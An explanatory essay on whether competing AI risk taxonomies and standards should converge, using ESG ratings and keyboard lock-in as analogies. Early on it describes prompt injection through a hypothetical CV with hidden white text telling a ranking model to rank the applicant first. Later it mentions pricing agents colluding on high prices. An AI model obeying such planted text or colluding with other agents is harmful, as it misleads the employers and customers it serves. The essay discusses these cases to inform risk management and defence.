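# Should competing AI risk taxonomies converge? What the history of standards suggests

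## What AI risk taxonomies, frameworks and standards are

An AI risk taxonomy sorts the ways AI can cause harm into named categories, such as privacy leaks, discrimination, cyberattacks or the loss of human control. Researchers, companies, governments and non-profit bodies have written dozens of them, most since 2020. There are also guides to managing the risks, standards that auditors can check against and, in the European Union, a law. *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri et al., 2026) collected 74 documents that contain a taxonomy and found that writers often use one word for different problems, or different words for the same one. People who write and use these taxonomies disagree over whether they should converge, and how far.

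### Taxonomy, framework, standard, law and control

A taxonomy names and classifies risks but doesn't cover who should deal with them or how. A framework describes how to manage risks, including who in an organisation looks for them, how staff measure them and who decides what to do. Frameworks are usually voluntary, and many include a taxonomy. A standard is a document that a recognised body has agreed and that people can use to judge conformity, meaning whether a product or an organisation meets the requirements. Some standards are certifiable, meaning an outside auditor can examine an organisation and issue a certificate. A law binds everyone within its scope, and a regulator or court can punish a breach.

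A control is a measure an organisation takes to reduce a risk, such as locking an account after several failed logins. Frameworks, standards and laws all contain or imply controls.

Authors in the field do not keep strictly to these meanings. Slattery and colleagues, for instance, use "framework" for almost any document that classifies risks. Definitions of "risk" also vary. The 2024 edition of *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues), which was later updated to cover 65 documents, found only eight documents that defined the word. Six combined the likelihood of an event with the severity of its consequences, one multiplied hazard, exposure and vulnerability, and one defined risk as the impact of uncertainty on objectives. The definition based on objectives can make a practical difference, because a danger to a company's objectives need not be a danger to the public.

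### One risk in seven documents

A large language model (LLM) receives its instructions and the material it works on as one stream of text, so it can treat the material as instructions. Attackers exploit this weakness through prompt injection, which is text that makes a model disobey its instructions. For example, if an employer uses a model to rank job applicants, an applicant could hide a line in their CV, in white text on a white background, telling the model to rank them first. SC Media distinguishes direct injection, where the user types the manipulative text, from indirect injection, where the text is in outside content that the model has to process. The CV is an example of indirect injection.

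The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, publishes a ranked list of ten security risks for applications built on language models. OWASP (2026) credits hundreds of security experts with the latest edition, published in August 2026, and says it is for developers, system architects and security teams. According to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, prompt injection ranks first, followed by sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency, which means giving a model more tools, permissions or freedom than its job needs. OWASP's main advice on injection is to assume that somebody will eventually get past the model's instructions, and to limit what the model can do and reach. For the CV tool, suitable controls might be software that strips out hidden text and a rule that a person reads each application before rejecting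 it.

OWASP used judgement to rank prompt injection first on its list. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reported that raw incident counts would have left it out of the top ten. OWASP's explanation is that teams work hard to prevent injection, so fewer successful attacks reach a public database. This may well be right, but the count would be just as low if practitioners overrated the threat.

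MITRE, an American non-profit that runs research centres for the federal government, maintains a different sort of threat list called ATLAS, which catalogues the tactics and techniques that attackers use against AI systems. Security analysts use it to describe an attack stage by stage and to plan tests. ATLAS lists prompt injection as a technique with its own identifier, used as one step in a longer attack, and does not rank it.

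The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023 for any organisation that builds or uses AI. The framework is voluntary and requires no outside checks. It groups risk management under four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. A supplement on generative AI, published in July 2024, treats prompt injection as an information security risk and suggests red-teaming, in which testers attack their own organisation's system. An employer who followed the framework would record that the CV tool reads text from strangers, test it with doctored CVs, count how many succeed, decide whether that rate is tolerable and name the person responsible for the decision.

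ISO/IEC 42001, which the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission published in December 2023, is designed for outside checking. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and procedures an organisation uses to oversee its AI. Companies of any kind can seek a certificate and show it to customers. The auditor looks for a procedure for assessing risks, evidence that the employer applied it to the CV tool, and a reasoned choice of controls. Whether the audit covers prompt injection depends largely on the employer's own risk assessment, and the auditor would not normally test the tool with a doctored CV.

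The EU AI Act is a law that the European Commission proposed in 2021 and the European Parliament and the Council adopted in 2024. It binds those who supply or use AI in the EU and places the heaviest duties on "high-risk" uses, which include recruitment. Article 15 requires providers of high-risk systems to protect them against outsiders who exploit their weaknesses, including through inputs designed to cause a model to make mistakes. The article does not use the phrase "prompt injection", but its wording plausibly covers hidden text in a CV.

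It is harder to tell how much protection would be enough, because the Act states its requirements in general terms and leaves the detail to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues noted in *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026) that the full list of these standards had still not appeared after the deadline. An amendment in force since July 2026 has also postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 at the earliest.

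Two more taxonomies cover what people ask a model or what it answers. AIR 2024, by Zeng and colleagues at universities and companies, draws 314 types of risk from government regulations and AI companies' policies. Researchers and developers use it to test whether a model refuses requests that these rules forbid. MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities, keeps a list of twelve hazards, from violent crime to defamation, for its AILuminate test, which grades chatbots by how often they give unsafe answers. The MLCommons list would not cover the doctored CV, because a ranking of job applicants contains no hazardous text.

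### How the MIT AI Risk Repository counts the lists

The figure of 74 comes from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a public database that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the University of Queensland maintain. To build it, Slattery and colleagues searched Scopus, an index of academic literature, and seven preprint servers in April 2024. They looked for work that mentioned artificial intelligence along with a word such as "framework" or "taxonomy" and a word such as "risk" or "harm". Citation searches and experts' suggestions brought the total to 17,288 records.

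Two reviewers then screened titles and abstracts using software that learns from each decision and moves the papers most likely to be relevant to the front of the queue. They stopped after 7,945 records, when they were no longer finding relevant papers, and left the other 9,343 unscreened. The team already knew that four papers were essential. The software's first model ranked one of them several thousand places down the queue, and only a second model brought it to the top. The reviewers assessed 91 documents in full and kept 43.

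Later additions have come from recommendations. By December 2025 the team had received 122 and accepted 31, bringing the total to 74 documents. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025) reports growth from about 770 risk categories, drawn from 43 documents, in August 2024 to more than 1,700 in the fourth version sixteen months later. There are certainly more than 74 AI risk lists, because the team left out documents in languages other than English and those that deal with a single sector or a single kind of risk. These rules would seem to exclude OWASP's list, which covers only security.

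The team copied every category and subcategory of risk from each document into the database, in the original wording. The 2026 version has 1,725 such entries. The number of distinct risks is much smaller, because the database has a separate entry for each document that mentions privacy leaks, for example, and 87 entries do not fit the team's definition of a risk.

To sort the entries, the team picked an existing scheme, classified a sample with it, revised it to cover what did not fit, and tried again. After three rounds, Roman Yampolskiy's 2016 classification of pathways to dangerous AI became the Causal Taxonomy. It records whether a human or an AI system causes the risk, whether the outcome is intentional, and whether the risk arises before or after deployment, with an "other" option for each. The Domain Taxonomy is based on a 2022 taxonomy of language-model risks by Weidinger of Google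 DeepMind and colleagues, to which the team added system safety failures, security attacks and competition between developers. It has seven domains, such as "misinformation" and "privacy and security", and 24 subdomains.

The team wanted one scheme but ended up with two, because some documents classify how a risk comes about and others classify the harm itself. Slattery and colleagues give the example of "Humans create dangerous AI by mistake", a category with no counterpart in a list that contains "Misuse" or "Noisy Training Data". The doctored CV would go into the Causal Taxonomy as human, intentional and post-deployment, and into the Domain Taxonomy under security vulnerabilities and attacks. Another coder might place it elsewhere. A single reviewer classified each risk, and the team has not tested whether outsiders would sort new risks the same way. The database also leaves out how likely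 or severe each risk is, so the number of entries under a heading shows only how much attention authors have given it.

### Why new taxonomies keep appearing

Taxonomies differ partly because of who writes them and for whom. Of the 65 documents in the earlier edition, 35 had a corresponding author at a university, 15 at a company, and 15 at a government, international or non-governmental body. Application developers want to know which weaknesses to fix, regulators want categories they can attach legal duties to, and auditors need categories they can turn into tests. Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026), whose firm Eticas audits AI systems, wrote *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* to meet the auditors' need. They argue that almost all existing taxonomies stop at naming risks.

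Their worked example is the leak of personal data. In a public benchmark, an early version of GPT-4 never disclosed an email address placed in its context when it had seen no example of such a disclosure, but it did so in 51% of trials after one example and 84% after three. Eticas uses thresholds to convert each rate into a severity score, and the worst score sets the grade, which here is E, the lowest. None of the general-purpose lists would take an auditor from a risk to a grade, so there is a fair case for a new taxonomy that does.

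The taxonomies also classify different things, so a writer who accepts the existing lists may still find their units unsuitable. OWASP lists weaknesses in an application, ATLAS lists attackers' moves, MLCommons lists kinds of harmful answer, and the Act lists duties on a provider. IBM's AI Risk Atlas and a scheme from TC260, a Chinese standards committee, both sort risks by source, which in IBM's case includes training data and a model's output. Galdon Clavell and colleagues separate a risk from its mechanisms, so they treat leaks of training data and leaks of data from the current conversation as one risk with two tests.

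The MIT group has run into the same problem with its own work. To rate how serious individual incidents are, it needed another scheme, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy*, which has 13 types of harm at five levels of severity. Ten of the types are adapted from a list by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. The group also built a database of controls, which has more than 2,200 measures from 47 documents, classified under five taxonomies, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Risk Mitigations* page. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) describes a joint project that mapped over 1,000 laws, standards and policies to several more taxonomies. The group's purpose is to provide a common frame of reference, but it sensibly keeps adding schemes because rating past incidents and listing controls are different tasks.

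Commercial interest also plays a part, although it is hard to say how large. Eticas publishes its categories and its 32 established subcategories for free but withholds the severity thresholds for everything except its worked examples, so every organisation that adopts the free part is a possible customer for the rest. OWASP (2026) announced its new list alongside four new corporate sponsors and a directory of security products. In the same announcement, a co-founder of Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, said enterprises should start with the risk of excessive agency. None of this shows that sponsors influenced the ranking, and OWASP did test its experts' views against thousands of incidents, but firms gain from a list's existence whatever is on it.

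There are also disagreements of principle. Domino and Weedon (2026), in *Who Is AI Risk For?*, argue from a human rights standpoint that lists of AI risks look neutral but reflect people's decisions about which harms to list and which to measure. In their view, technical vocabulary favours technical fixes over questions of rights and remedy. Anyone who agrees has a reason to write a different list instead of adding to an existing one.

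The most straightforward reason for new taxonomies is new technology. The nine documents that the MIT group added in December 2025 include taxonomies for robots and other AI with a physical body, for AI systems that carry out scientific experiments, and for public chatbots. As language models began to act through tools, OWASP (2026) produced a separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications, and excessive agency rose from sixth to third place on its older list. OWASP and MIT absorb such changes by regularly publishing new versions of their taxonomies, but Slattery and colleagues found that few taxonomies describe any process for revision. When nobody is responsible for updating a taxonomy, a researcher who notices a new risk will usually find it easier to publish another.

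## What convergence can mean, and the arguments for and against it

Many writers on AI governance think the number of taxonomies, frameworks and laws has become a problem, but they propose different remedies. Some want one document for everybody, and others would leave every document as it is and add a table of equivalents. People call all of these remedies convergence, but an objection to one may not apply to another.

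### Five kinds of convergence

The most complete kind of convergence is a single text that everyone uses. The EU AI Act is an example, because an EU regulation applies directly in all 27 member states, in place of the national laws they might otherwise have passed.

Authorities can also keep separate texts but give them the same substance. The boards behind IFRS and US GAAP, the international and American rules for company accounts, tried to do this deliberately, but it can also happen with little coordination. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, compared AI frameworks in *Common guideposts to promote interoperability in AI risk management* and found that they all follow a similar process, which is sometimes functionally equivalent. A company that has worked through one of them has probably done much of the work for another.

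Under mutual recognition, each authority keeps its own rules and accepts results obtained under the other's. The US Food and Drug Administration and the EU's medicines regulators, for example, rely on each other's inspections of drug factories. This requires a result to accept, such as an inspection report or a certificate. Most AI risk taxonomies produce none, so mutual recognition is an option for laws and for certifiable standards like ISO/IEC 42001, but hardly for a list of risks.

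A crosswalk links items in one document to items in another without changing either text. The OECD's due diligence guidance for responsible AI contains a simple one, which sets the OECD's meaning of "due diligence" beside the meaning in the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights.

Finally, documents can share a common core and differ in the rest. *Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of AI governance, recommends this for regulation. Countries would agree on principles such as risk-based classification, human oversight and monitoring after deployment, and adapt the rules to local conditions. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) similarly advises a company to keep one set of controls and vary only the legal details for each jurisdiction.

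*Position* (2026) proposes a common core, although its call for protocols like those of ISO might suggest a single text for all. The proposal would leave every law in place and attach a machine-readable label to each AI system, with comparable figures for bias, energy use and the origin of its data.

### How two classifications can disagree

Two assessors of the same tool for ranking job applicants can reach different verdicts for three reasons. They may differ in scope. OWASP ranks prompt injection, such as hidden instructions in a CV, as its top risk, while MLCommons has no category for it. They may both cover injection but measure it differently, one by the share of doctored CVs that succeed and the other by the number of attacks that companies report. Or they may agree that 5% of doctored CVs succeed but disagree about how much that matters, because one gives injection more weight in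 the overall grade or sets a stricter threshold for failure.

*Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) separated these sources of disagreement in ESG ratings, which investors use to judge companies' environmental, social and governance performance. For 924 companies that all six agencies in the study had rated, the correlation between two agencies' scores averaged 0.54 and ranged from 0.38 to 0.71. By comparison, credit ratings from different agencies correlate at about 0.99.

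Each agency used between 38 and 282 indicators and grouped them under different headings, which prevented direct comparison. The researchers therefore sorted all 709 indicators into their own 64 categories, such as water or labour practices, and averaged each agency's indicators within a category. One agency might judge labour practices by staff turnover and another by the number of court cases. The researchers then estimated the weight each agency gave to each category. These estimates explained between 79% and 99% of the variation in the published ratings.

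Once they had the weights, they could split the gap between any two agencies into three parts. Scope was the part that came from categories only one agency covered. They found the part due to measurement by applying identical weights to the categories both agencies covered, so that any remaining difference had to come from the scores. The rest was due to weight. On average, measurement accounted for 56% of the divergence, scope for 38% and weight for 6%.

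The ranking of measurement above scope is less certain than it appears from these figures. When the researchers used a regression-based method instead, scope mattered as much as measurement, though weight was still minor. The split also depends on how broad the categories are. If the researchers had matched only identical indicators, all the disagreement would have counted as scope, and when they used a broader scheme of 26 categories, the share of measurement rose to 60%. A common taxonomy with broad headings can therefore make two assessors look closer in scope by moving their disagreement inside the headings, where it counts as measurement.

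A shared vocabulary can resolve disagreements that are only about words and reveal differences in scope. Only ten of the 64 categories appeared in all six ratings, and taxes was not among them. To close such a gap, agencies would have to add or drop categories. The shared vocabulary did not remove the 56% of disagreement that came from measurement, which arose within categories covered by both agencies in a comparison, after the researchers had put the indicators under common headings. Agencies would need common tests and better data to reduce it. Aligning the weights would be the easiest step but would achieve the least.

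Some of these disagreements may not need to be resolved. Berg and colleagues consider differences in scope and weight legitimate because investors care about different things, but see measurement as the real problem if ratings should rest on observable facts. They suggest that regulators require agencies to map their data to a common taxonomy while leaving them free to choose their own methods. Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) opposed standardising the ratings themselves, arguing that this would lock in an imperfect measure, let companies manipulate it and discourage research into better ones. The two positions are compatible because agencies can map their data to a common taxonomy and still produce different ratings.

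The ESG percentages do not carry over to AI. ESG agencies all score companies, whereas most AI risk taxonomies only name risks, so two such taxonomies can differ in scope and category boundaries but not in measurement. The comparison is closer for audits and benchmarks, where assessors produce scores. There the ESG study gives good reason to expect that much of the disagreement will remain even if assessors agree on names.

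### Network benefits and lock-in

A standard is often more useful to each user when other people use it too. For example, a supplier and a customer who share a list of risks can discuss a problem without translating between different sets of terms. Economists call this a network benefit, and it can make a group slow to leave a poor standard.

Suppose ten organisations use a standard, and each gets a benefit equal to the standard's quality plus 0.5 for every other user. The old standard has a quality of 1, so each organisation's benefit is 1 + (9 × 0.5) = 5.5. A new standard has a quality of 3. If all ten switched together, each would get 3 + (9 × 0.5) = 7.5, but an organisation that switched alone would get only 3.

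| Others already on the new standard | Gain from staying on the old | Gain from switching |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 | 3 |
| 1 | 5 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 4.5 |
| 9 | 1 | 7.5 |

After three organisations have moved, it pays every other one to follow. The difficulty is finding the three.

Farrell and Saloner (1985), in *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation*, asked whether benefits of this kind can trap an industry in an inferior standard. They found that this cannot happen if the firms have identical preferences and complete information. Suppose the organisations in the example decide one after another. If the first nine have moved, the tenth will follow, since 7.5 is better than 1. The ninth knows this, and the same reasoning works back to the first, who can move, confident that the rest will follow. With incomplete information, each may wait to see whether the others really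 want the new standard, and the group can stay where it is, which Farrell and Saloner call excess inertia.

Negotiation helps a group coordinate a switch, and so does a leader. *Coordination Through Committees and Markets* (Farrell and Saloner, 1988) compares a committee, whose members negotiate before anyone commits, with a market in which one firm commits first and others follow. The transition still involves losses, and *Installed Base and Compatibility* (Farrell and Saloner, 1986) showed that when users can move only gradually, the early ones bear a disproportionate share of them. The first three switchers in the table lose 2.5, 1.5 and 0.5 when they move. A group can also switch too readily, because switching strands those who stay behind. If seven organisations switched and three could not, those three would drop from 5.5 to 2.

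Suppose a crosswalk let an organisation gain 0.3 from each user of a different standard, compared with 0.5 from each user of the same one. An organisation that switched alone would then get 3 + (9 × 0.3) = 5.7, slightly more than it had before, so it would no longer need to wait for the others. All ten would still do better by sharing one standard, at 7.5 each.

Economists disagree about how often lock-in happens outside such models, and the typewriter keyboard has been their main test case. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) argues that the QWERTY layout won through an accident of timing. Christopher Sholes, an American inventor, and his partners developed it in the early 1870s while trying to stop the machine's metal arms from jamming. Later machines avoided the problem, and some had a keyboard whose home row held ten letters that could spell over 70% of English words. But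 by then typists had begun to learn touch typing on QWERTY machines. Employers bought keyboards that typists knew, typists learned the keyboard that employers had, and makers could change their machines more cheaply than typists could retrain. Between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of rival machines began to offer QWERTY as well. David cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s as evidence that a better layout existed. In these experiments, retraining typists on August Dvorak's keyboard appeared to pay for itself within ten days.

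Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, replied that there was virtually no evidence of QWERTY's inferiority. They gave a shorter account in *Typing Errors* (Reason, 1996). The Navy had calculated progress differently for its QWERTY and Dvorak typists, which cut the QWERTY group's measured improvement by almost half. Earle Strong, who tested the keyboards for the US government in the 1950s, reported that Dvorak had run the Navy experiment himself. In Strong's own test, ten typists needed more than 25 days of training, at four hours a day, to regain their old speed on Dvorak's layout. They then improved more slowly than a matched group that kept practising on QWERTY.

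Galbraith and Kay (2025), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, defended the original design. Typewriters were most likely to jam when a typist struck two letters whose arms were next to each other. In Mark Twain's *Life on the Mississippi*, such pairs occur 146 times with QWERTY and 2,358 times with Dvorak. QWERTY was therefore a good choice for the machines of the 1870s, but this does not settle whether it was the best choice once typewriters no longer jammed.

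Laboratory results are also mixed. Hossain and Morgan ran sixty contests between two platforms, and their subjects never got stuck on the inferior one, according to Marginal Revolution's *Do people get stuck on QWERTY?* (2009). Heggedal and Helland's *Platform Selection in the Lab* (2014) reproduced that result, then raised a single payoff that a player could collect only when the group failed to coordinate. In one version of the game, this change reduced the better platform's final share from above 80% to below 30%. Giving the inferior platform a head start also made coordination harder. The economist Daniel Spulber argues that lock-in is rare because consumers do coordinate. QWERTY is weak evidence that lock-in is common, but the 2014 experiment shows that people can miss the better option even when it is plainly better for everyone.

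Companies are probably under less pressure to use an established AI taxonomy than typists are to use the standard keyboard layout, because a company can use OWASP's list and ATLAS at the same time. The pressure would be stronger if regulators wrote a taxonomy into law or companies built it into their software and reporting systems.

### The case for convergence

The argument for making taxonomies common has four premises:

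1. Differences between taxonomies cause misunderstanding and duplicated work.
2. A common scheme would remove those differences.
3. Organisations would put the effort they saved into safety.
4. Little of value would be lost.

Supporters can cite many complaints as evidence that differences cause misunderstanding and duplication. Galdon Clavell and colleagues find the MIT repository of limited practical use because it does not translate its sources into one vocabulary. According to *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026), companies are unsure whom to hire to check their compliance with so many rules and standards. *Position* describes the differences between national regimes as a trade barrier that burdens small firms most. The main objection is that a difference creates a burden only when somebody has to work with both versions. A chatbot tester who uses the MLCommons hazards and a security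 analyst who uses ATLAS may never need to translate between them, so the number of lists is a poor measure of the burden.

A common scheme also would not necessarily remove the differences that matter. People can interpret the same words differently, and the ESG study suggests that they will measure the same category differently. Even under identical rules, two regulators could duplicate work by each insisting on their own inspection. Mutual recognition, in which each accepts the other's inspections, would solve that problem.

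The argument from saved effort assumes that companies will spend that effort on safety. A company that saves a month of paperwork could test its models for another month, or it could cut its compliance budget. The people who compare documents may also lack the skills to test models. Supporters therefore need a further reason, such as a regulator's demand for more testing, to expect companies to use the savings for safety work.

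How much would be lost depends on the kind of convergence. A crosswalk leaves every text intact, while replacing them with a single text discards whatever that text omits. The loss may be hard to notice, because people will tend to record incidents under the headings they have. It also matters who chooses the headings. *Position* favours common protocols but warns that standards can entrench large companies and shut out firms from poorer countries. The *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) raises a related concern, that poorer countries may have to adopt standards they had little power to shape, but attributes this partly to fragmentation. It accepts that countries have legitimate reasons to differ, but objects when the differences prevent a shared minimum of protection for people's rights.

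### The case for pluralism

The argument for keeping several taxonomies also has four premises:

1. No scheme is complete.
2. Comparing rival schemes reveals what each of them omits.
3. The owners of a single scheme would revise it slowly.
4. Crosswalks make it cheap to keep several schemes.

Every scheme is almost certainly incomplete, but this supports having many only if their gaps differ. Authors who read the same literature and borrow from one another may all miss the same risk. Supporters of convergence can also reply that a common scheme could combine the categories of all the existing ones.

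Rival lists reveal omissions only when someone compares them, and comparison requires common categories. Berg and colleagues could tell which ESG rating agencies ignored lobbying only after sorting every indicator under one set of headings. Pluralists who rely on rival lists to reveal omissions therefore need some convergence, at least in the vocabulary for comparing lists.

The objection to the argument about slow revision is that particular institutions are at fault, rather than the use of a single scheme, since OWASP keeps its list up to date. Pluralists can answer that when there are several lists, users of a neglected one can turn to another. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) weighed a similar choice for international institutions. It concluded that a well-designed central body could coordinate policy and might deter states from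 seeking out the most convenient forum, but that locking in an inadequate structure could be worse than fragmentation.

The work crosswalks require depends on how many documents people want to connect. Linking each of the 74 documents in the MIT repository directly to every other would take 2,701 crosswalks, and revising one document could put 73 of them out of date. The linked items may also overlap only in part. Mapping each document once to a central reference scheme would take only 74 crosswalks, but that scheme would be a common taxonomy, and any distinction missing from its categories would be lost.

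## What one AI risk taxonomy misses and what many of them cost

Pluralists say that every taxonomy is incomplete, and the MIT AI Risk Repository can be used to check how incomplete. Its team counted how many of the repository's subdomains, such as "fraud, scams, and targeted manipulation", each document mentioned.

### How much one list covers

MIT's computer science and AI laboratory, CSAIL, announced the first results in 2024. The 43 documents then in the database mentioned an average of 34% of 23 subdomains. Nearly a quarter mentioned less than 20%, or at most four subdomains. The most comprehensive, a paper on AI assistants by Gabriel and colleagues, reached 70%. A 2026 paper by Slattery and colleagues supersedes those figures. It covers 74 documents, which mention an average of 8 of 24 subdomains, with a range of 1 to 20.

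| Edition | Documents | Subdomains | Average coverage | Widest coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 43 | 23 | 34% | 70% |
| 2025 | 65 | 24 | 33% | 79% |
| 2026 | 74 | 24 | 33% | 83% |

The average has barely moved, so the newer lists seem to be about as incomplete as the older ones.

These percentages depend on how finely the team divides up the risks and how it classifies each entry. In the 2025 edition, the average document mentioned a third of the subdomains but about 65% of the seven broader domains, going by the shares that Slattery and colleagues give for each domain. The team put each entry only in its most relevant subdomain, even if it touched on several, which makes lists with broad headings look narrower than they are. The paper by Gabriel and colleagues was counted as covering about 16 of 23 subdomains in 2024 and 19 of 24 in 2025. Only one of the three extra subdomains can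 be the new one, so the team had presumably reclassified some of the paper's entries.

A low score can also be reasonable. Thirteen of the 74 documents are about large language models and did not need to cover robots or credit scoring. But the scores are too generous in one respect, because the team built the subdomains from the same documents. A risk missing from all of them would not lower any score.

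The 2025 edition also gives the share of documents that mention each subdomain. Unfair discrimination is the most common at 63%, followed by privacy leaks at 59%, cyberattacks and weapons at 57%, and unreliable performance at 56%. Only 25% mention AI systems with dangerous capabilities, 21% competition between developers, 17% unequal performance across groups of people, and 16% the pollution of the information ecosystem. The least mentioned are risks from interactions between AI agents, at 5%, and the welfare of AI systems, at 3% (7% and 3% in the 2026 paper). Risks that arise after deployment account for 62% of entries, and those that arise before it account for 13%.

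### What several lists cover together

An organisation could use several lists to fill the gaps. If each list has a 34% chance of mentioning any given subdomain, independently of the other lists, the chance that three lists all omit it is 0.66³, or 0.29. Three average lists would then cover about 71% of the subdomains. Five would cover about 87%, because 0.66⁵ is 0.13.

This is too optimistic, because some subdomains are much more popular than others. Given each subdomain's actual share in the 2025 edition, three lists picked at random would cover about 68% of subdomains and five about 81%. The extra lists mostly repeat the popular subdomains. It would take about ten random lists to have an even chance of including one that mentions risks from interacting agents.

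Some of the lists are also related. The 74 documents include Weidinger and colleagues' 2022 taxonomy and two closely related papers, which probably have many of the same gaps. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also takes the main categories of its taxonomy of harms to children from two earlier taxonomies, one by Weidinger's group. Fashion also makes lists alike. Of the 74 documents, 93% were published after 2020, and 31 deal with language models, generative AI or general-purpose AI. An organisation that happened to choose related lists would probably gain less from the second and third than if it had picked lists at random.

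A careful choice could do better than a random one. Three lists of eight subdomains each could cover all 24 if they didn't overlap. Lists based on different kinds of evidence are good candidates for this. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) compared a taxonomy of safety measures, which MIT researchers had compiled from 13 policy and research documents, with the responses described in thousands of news reports of AI incidents. They added nine subcategories, including court action, compensation and denial. In each of the three incident databases they used, more than three quarters of the records they classified involved at least one of the nine.

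That figure exaggerates the gap. News reports cover lawsuits more than quiet engineering fixes, some of the new subcategories overlap with old ones, and nobody would expect a list of safety measures to include denial. Still, people who record what companies do after a failure will notice things that people who read policy documents do not. Similarly, when Jiao and colleagues tried out their borrowed categories on real cases, they found that the categories did not properly fit sexualisation, compulsive use or dependency on a chatbot, so they added types of harm for them.

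### How multi-agent risks reached the lists

Multi-agent risks arise when AI systems interact. They include conflict, collusion, failures that spread between agents, and new security weaknesses. For example, two shops' pricing agents might settle on high prices without being told to, and testing either agent alone would be unlikely to reveal the problem.

The first version of the MIT repository, in August 2024, had no subdomain for multi-agent risks. The third version, which the MIT AI Risk Initiative dates to April 2025, had one. Only about three of the 65 documents mentioned these risks at that point, and about five of 74 did by December 2025. A few authors therefore brought in a category that most lists still lack. Laws and policies seem to have the same gap, since the MIT AI Risk Initiative finds that AI governance documents cover security, privacy and transparency better than multi-agent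 risks or AI welfare.

We can't know how fast a single official list would have added the category, but the pace of official documents gives a rough idea. NIST published its generative AI supplement 18 months after its framework. The EU AI Act took three years from proposal to adoption, and Galdon Clavell and colleagues point out that the major regulations date from before AI agents were a common product. At that pace, an official list might have been a year or more behind the repository. But a list could have moved somewhat faster, because it needs far less agreement than a law, and an official body could hand it to a small team.

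The repository is a kind of single common list, and it added the subdomain within eight months. Its team could move quickly because it needed nobody else's consent. But it also relied on other people having already written about the risk, including Hammond and colleagues in a 2025 report devoted to it. A common list can stay current if its owners add categories from independent lists and people keep writing those lists.

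*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) notes that changing a taxonomy's categories makes it harder to compare one year with another, but that keeping them fixed can make them useless. In its example, a taxonomy based on the AI methods in use before transformers, the design behind today's language models, would now put most incidents under "other". *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2024) cites a UN advisory body that called a complete list of AI risks for all time a "fool's errand". Abercrombie and colleagues wrote a list anyway, and intend to keep revising it.

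### The same words for different things

Having many taxonomies duplicates compliance work and also causes confusion over terms. Slattery and colleagues give the example of "privacy", which in one document refers to the risk that a model might leak personal details from its training data and in another refers to freedom from government surveillance. A company that has dealt with the leaks has not addressed privacy in the second sense.

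The same risk also has different names in different taxonomies. The auditing firm Eticas matched what it called "PII leakage" (PII is personally identifiable information) to "data privacy" in NIST's supplement, "revealing personal information in output" in IBM's atlas and "unauthorised data disclosure" in a vocabulary from the World Wide Web Consortium. Eticas has since broadened its own category and renamed it "sensitive information leakage". Searching these documents for a single phrase would miss most of the relevant entries.

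Sidhu and colleagues argue that inconsistent definitions cause friction when they determine legal obligations, but that having several taxonomies can be useful because they answer different questions, such as why an incident happened and whom it harmed. Inconsistent definitions also make incident totals hard to compare. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, counts near misses as incidents, whereas the OECD's definition requires harm. Abercrombie and colleagues similarly complain that the AI Incident Database and their own collection, AIAAIC, classify harms differently.

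Confusion about the measures meant to reduce risk is harder to excuse. For *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations*, Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues (2025) extracted 831 measures from 13 documents and sorted them into 23 subcategories, a taxonomy that Popchanovska and colleagues later extended. All 13 documents referred to risk management, and the team filed 125 of the measures under that heading. But some documents did not define the term, and the rest differed in what they included. The measures ranged from checking whether an AI company's safety framework is adequate to updating the questions a buyer asks before purchasing a generative AI system. "Red teaming" also covered different methods, carried out by different people.

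The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025), an earlier report on the same work, warns that an organisation could claim to be doing risk management by taking almost any action that identifies or reduces a risk. In a 2023 survey it cites, which asked experts about 50 safety practices, 26% answered "I don't know" on enterprise risk management, more than for any other practice.

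Some of the confusion may come from the researchers' own category, which they defined broadly enough to include many different measures and which they say needs splitting up. But the definitions in the documents did differ, and a regulator who required "risk management" without saying more would be requiring very little.

### How far people agree on one taxonomy

A common taxonomy would help only if people applied it consistently. Several groups have tested this by having people classify the same incidents independently. Most report Krippendorff's alpha or Cohen's kappa, statistics that equal 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. By convention, researchers draw firm conclusions from an alpha above 0.80 and only tentative ones from an alpha between 0.67 and 0.80.

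Jiao and colleagues collected 1,331 incidents in which AI harmed or endangered children, and two team members separately classified 150 of them. Their agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.73 for the category of harm and 0.67 for the type of failure behind it. Kappa was only 0.58 for whether to mark a case for a plausible worst outcome. They disagreed most where categories overlap, as with improper use and malicious use.

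One of their cases shows how much room there is for judgement. Students in the Spanish town of Almendralejo used an app to make fake nude images of their classmates. The team classed this as harm to the girls' dignity rather than psychological harm, because the harm lay in how the images presented them to others. Another coder could reasonably have chosen the psychological category.

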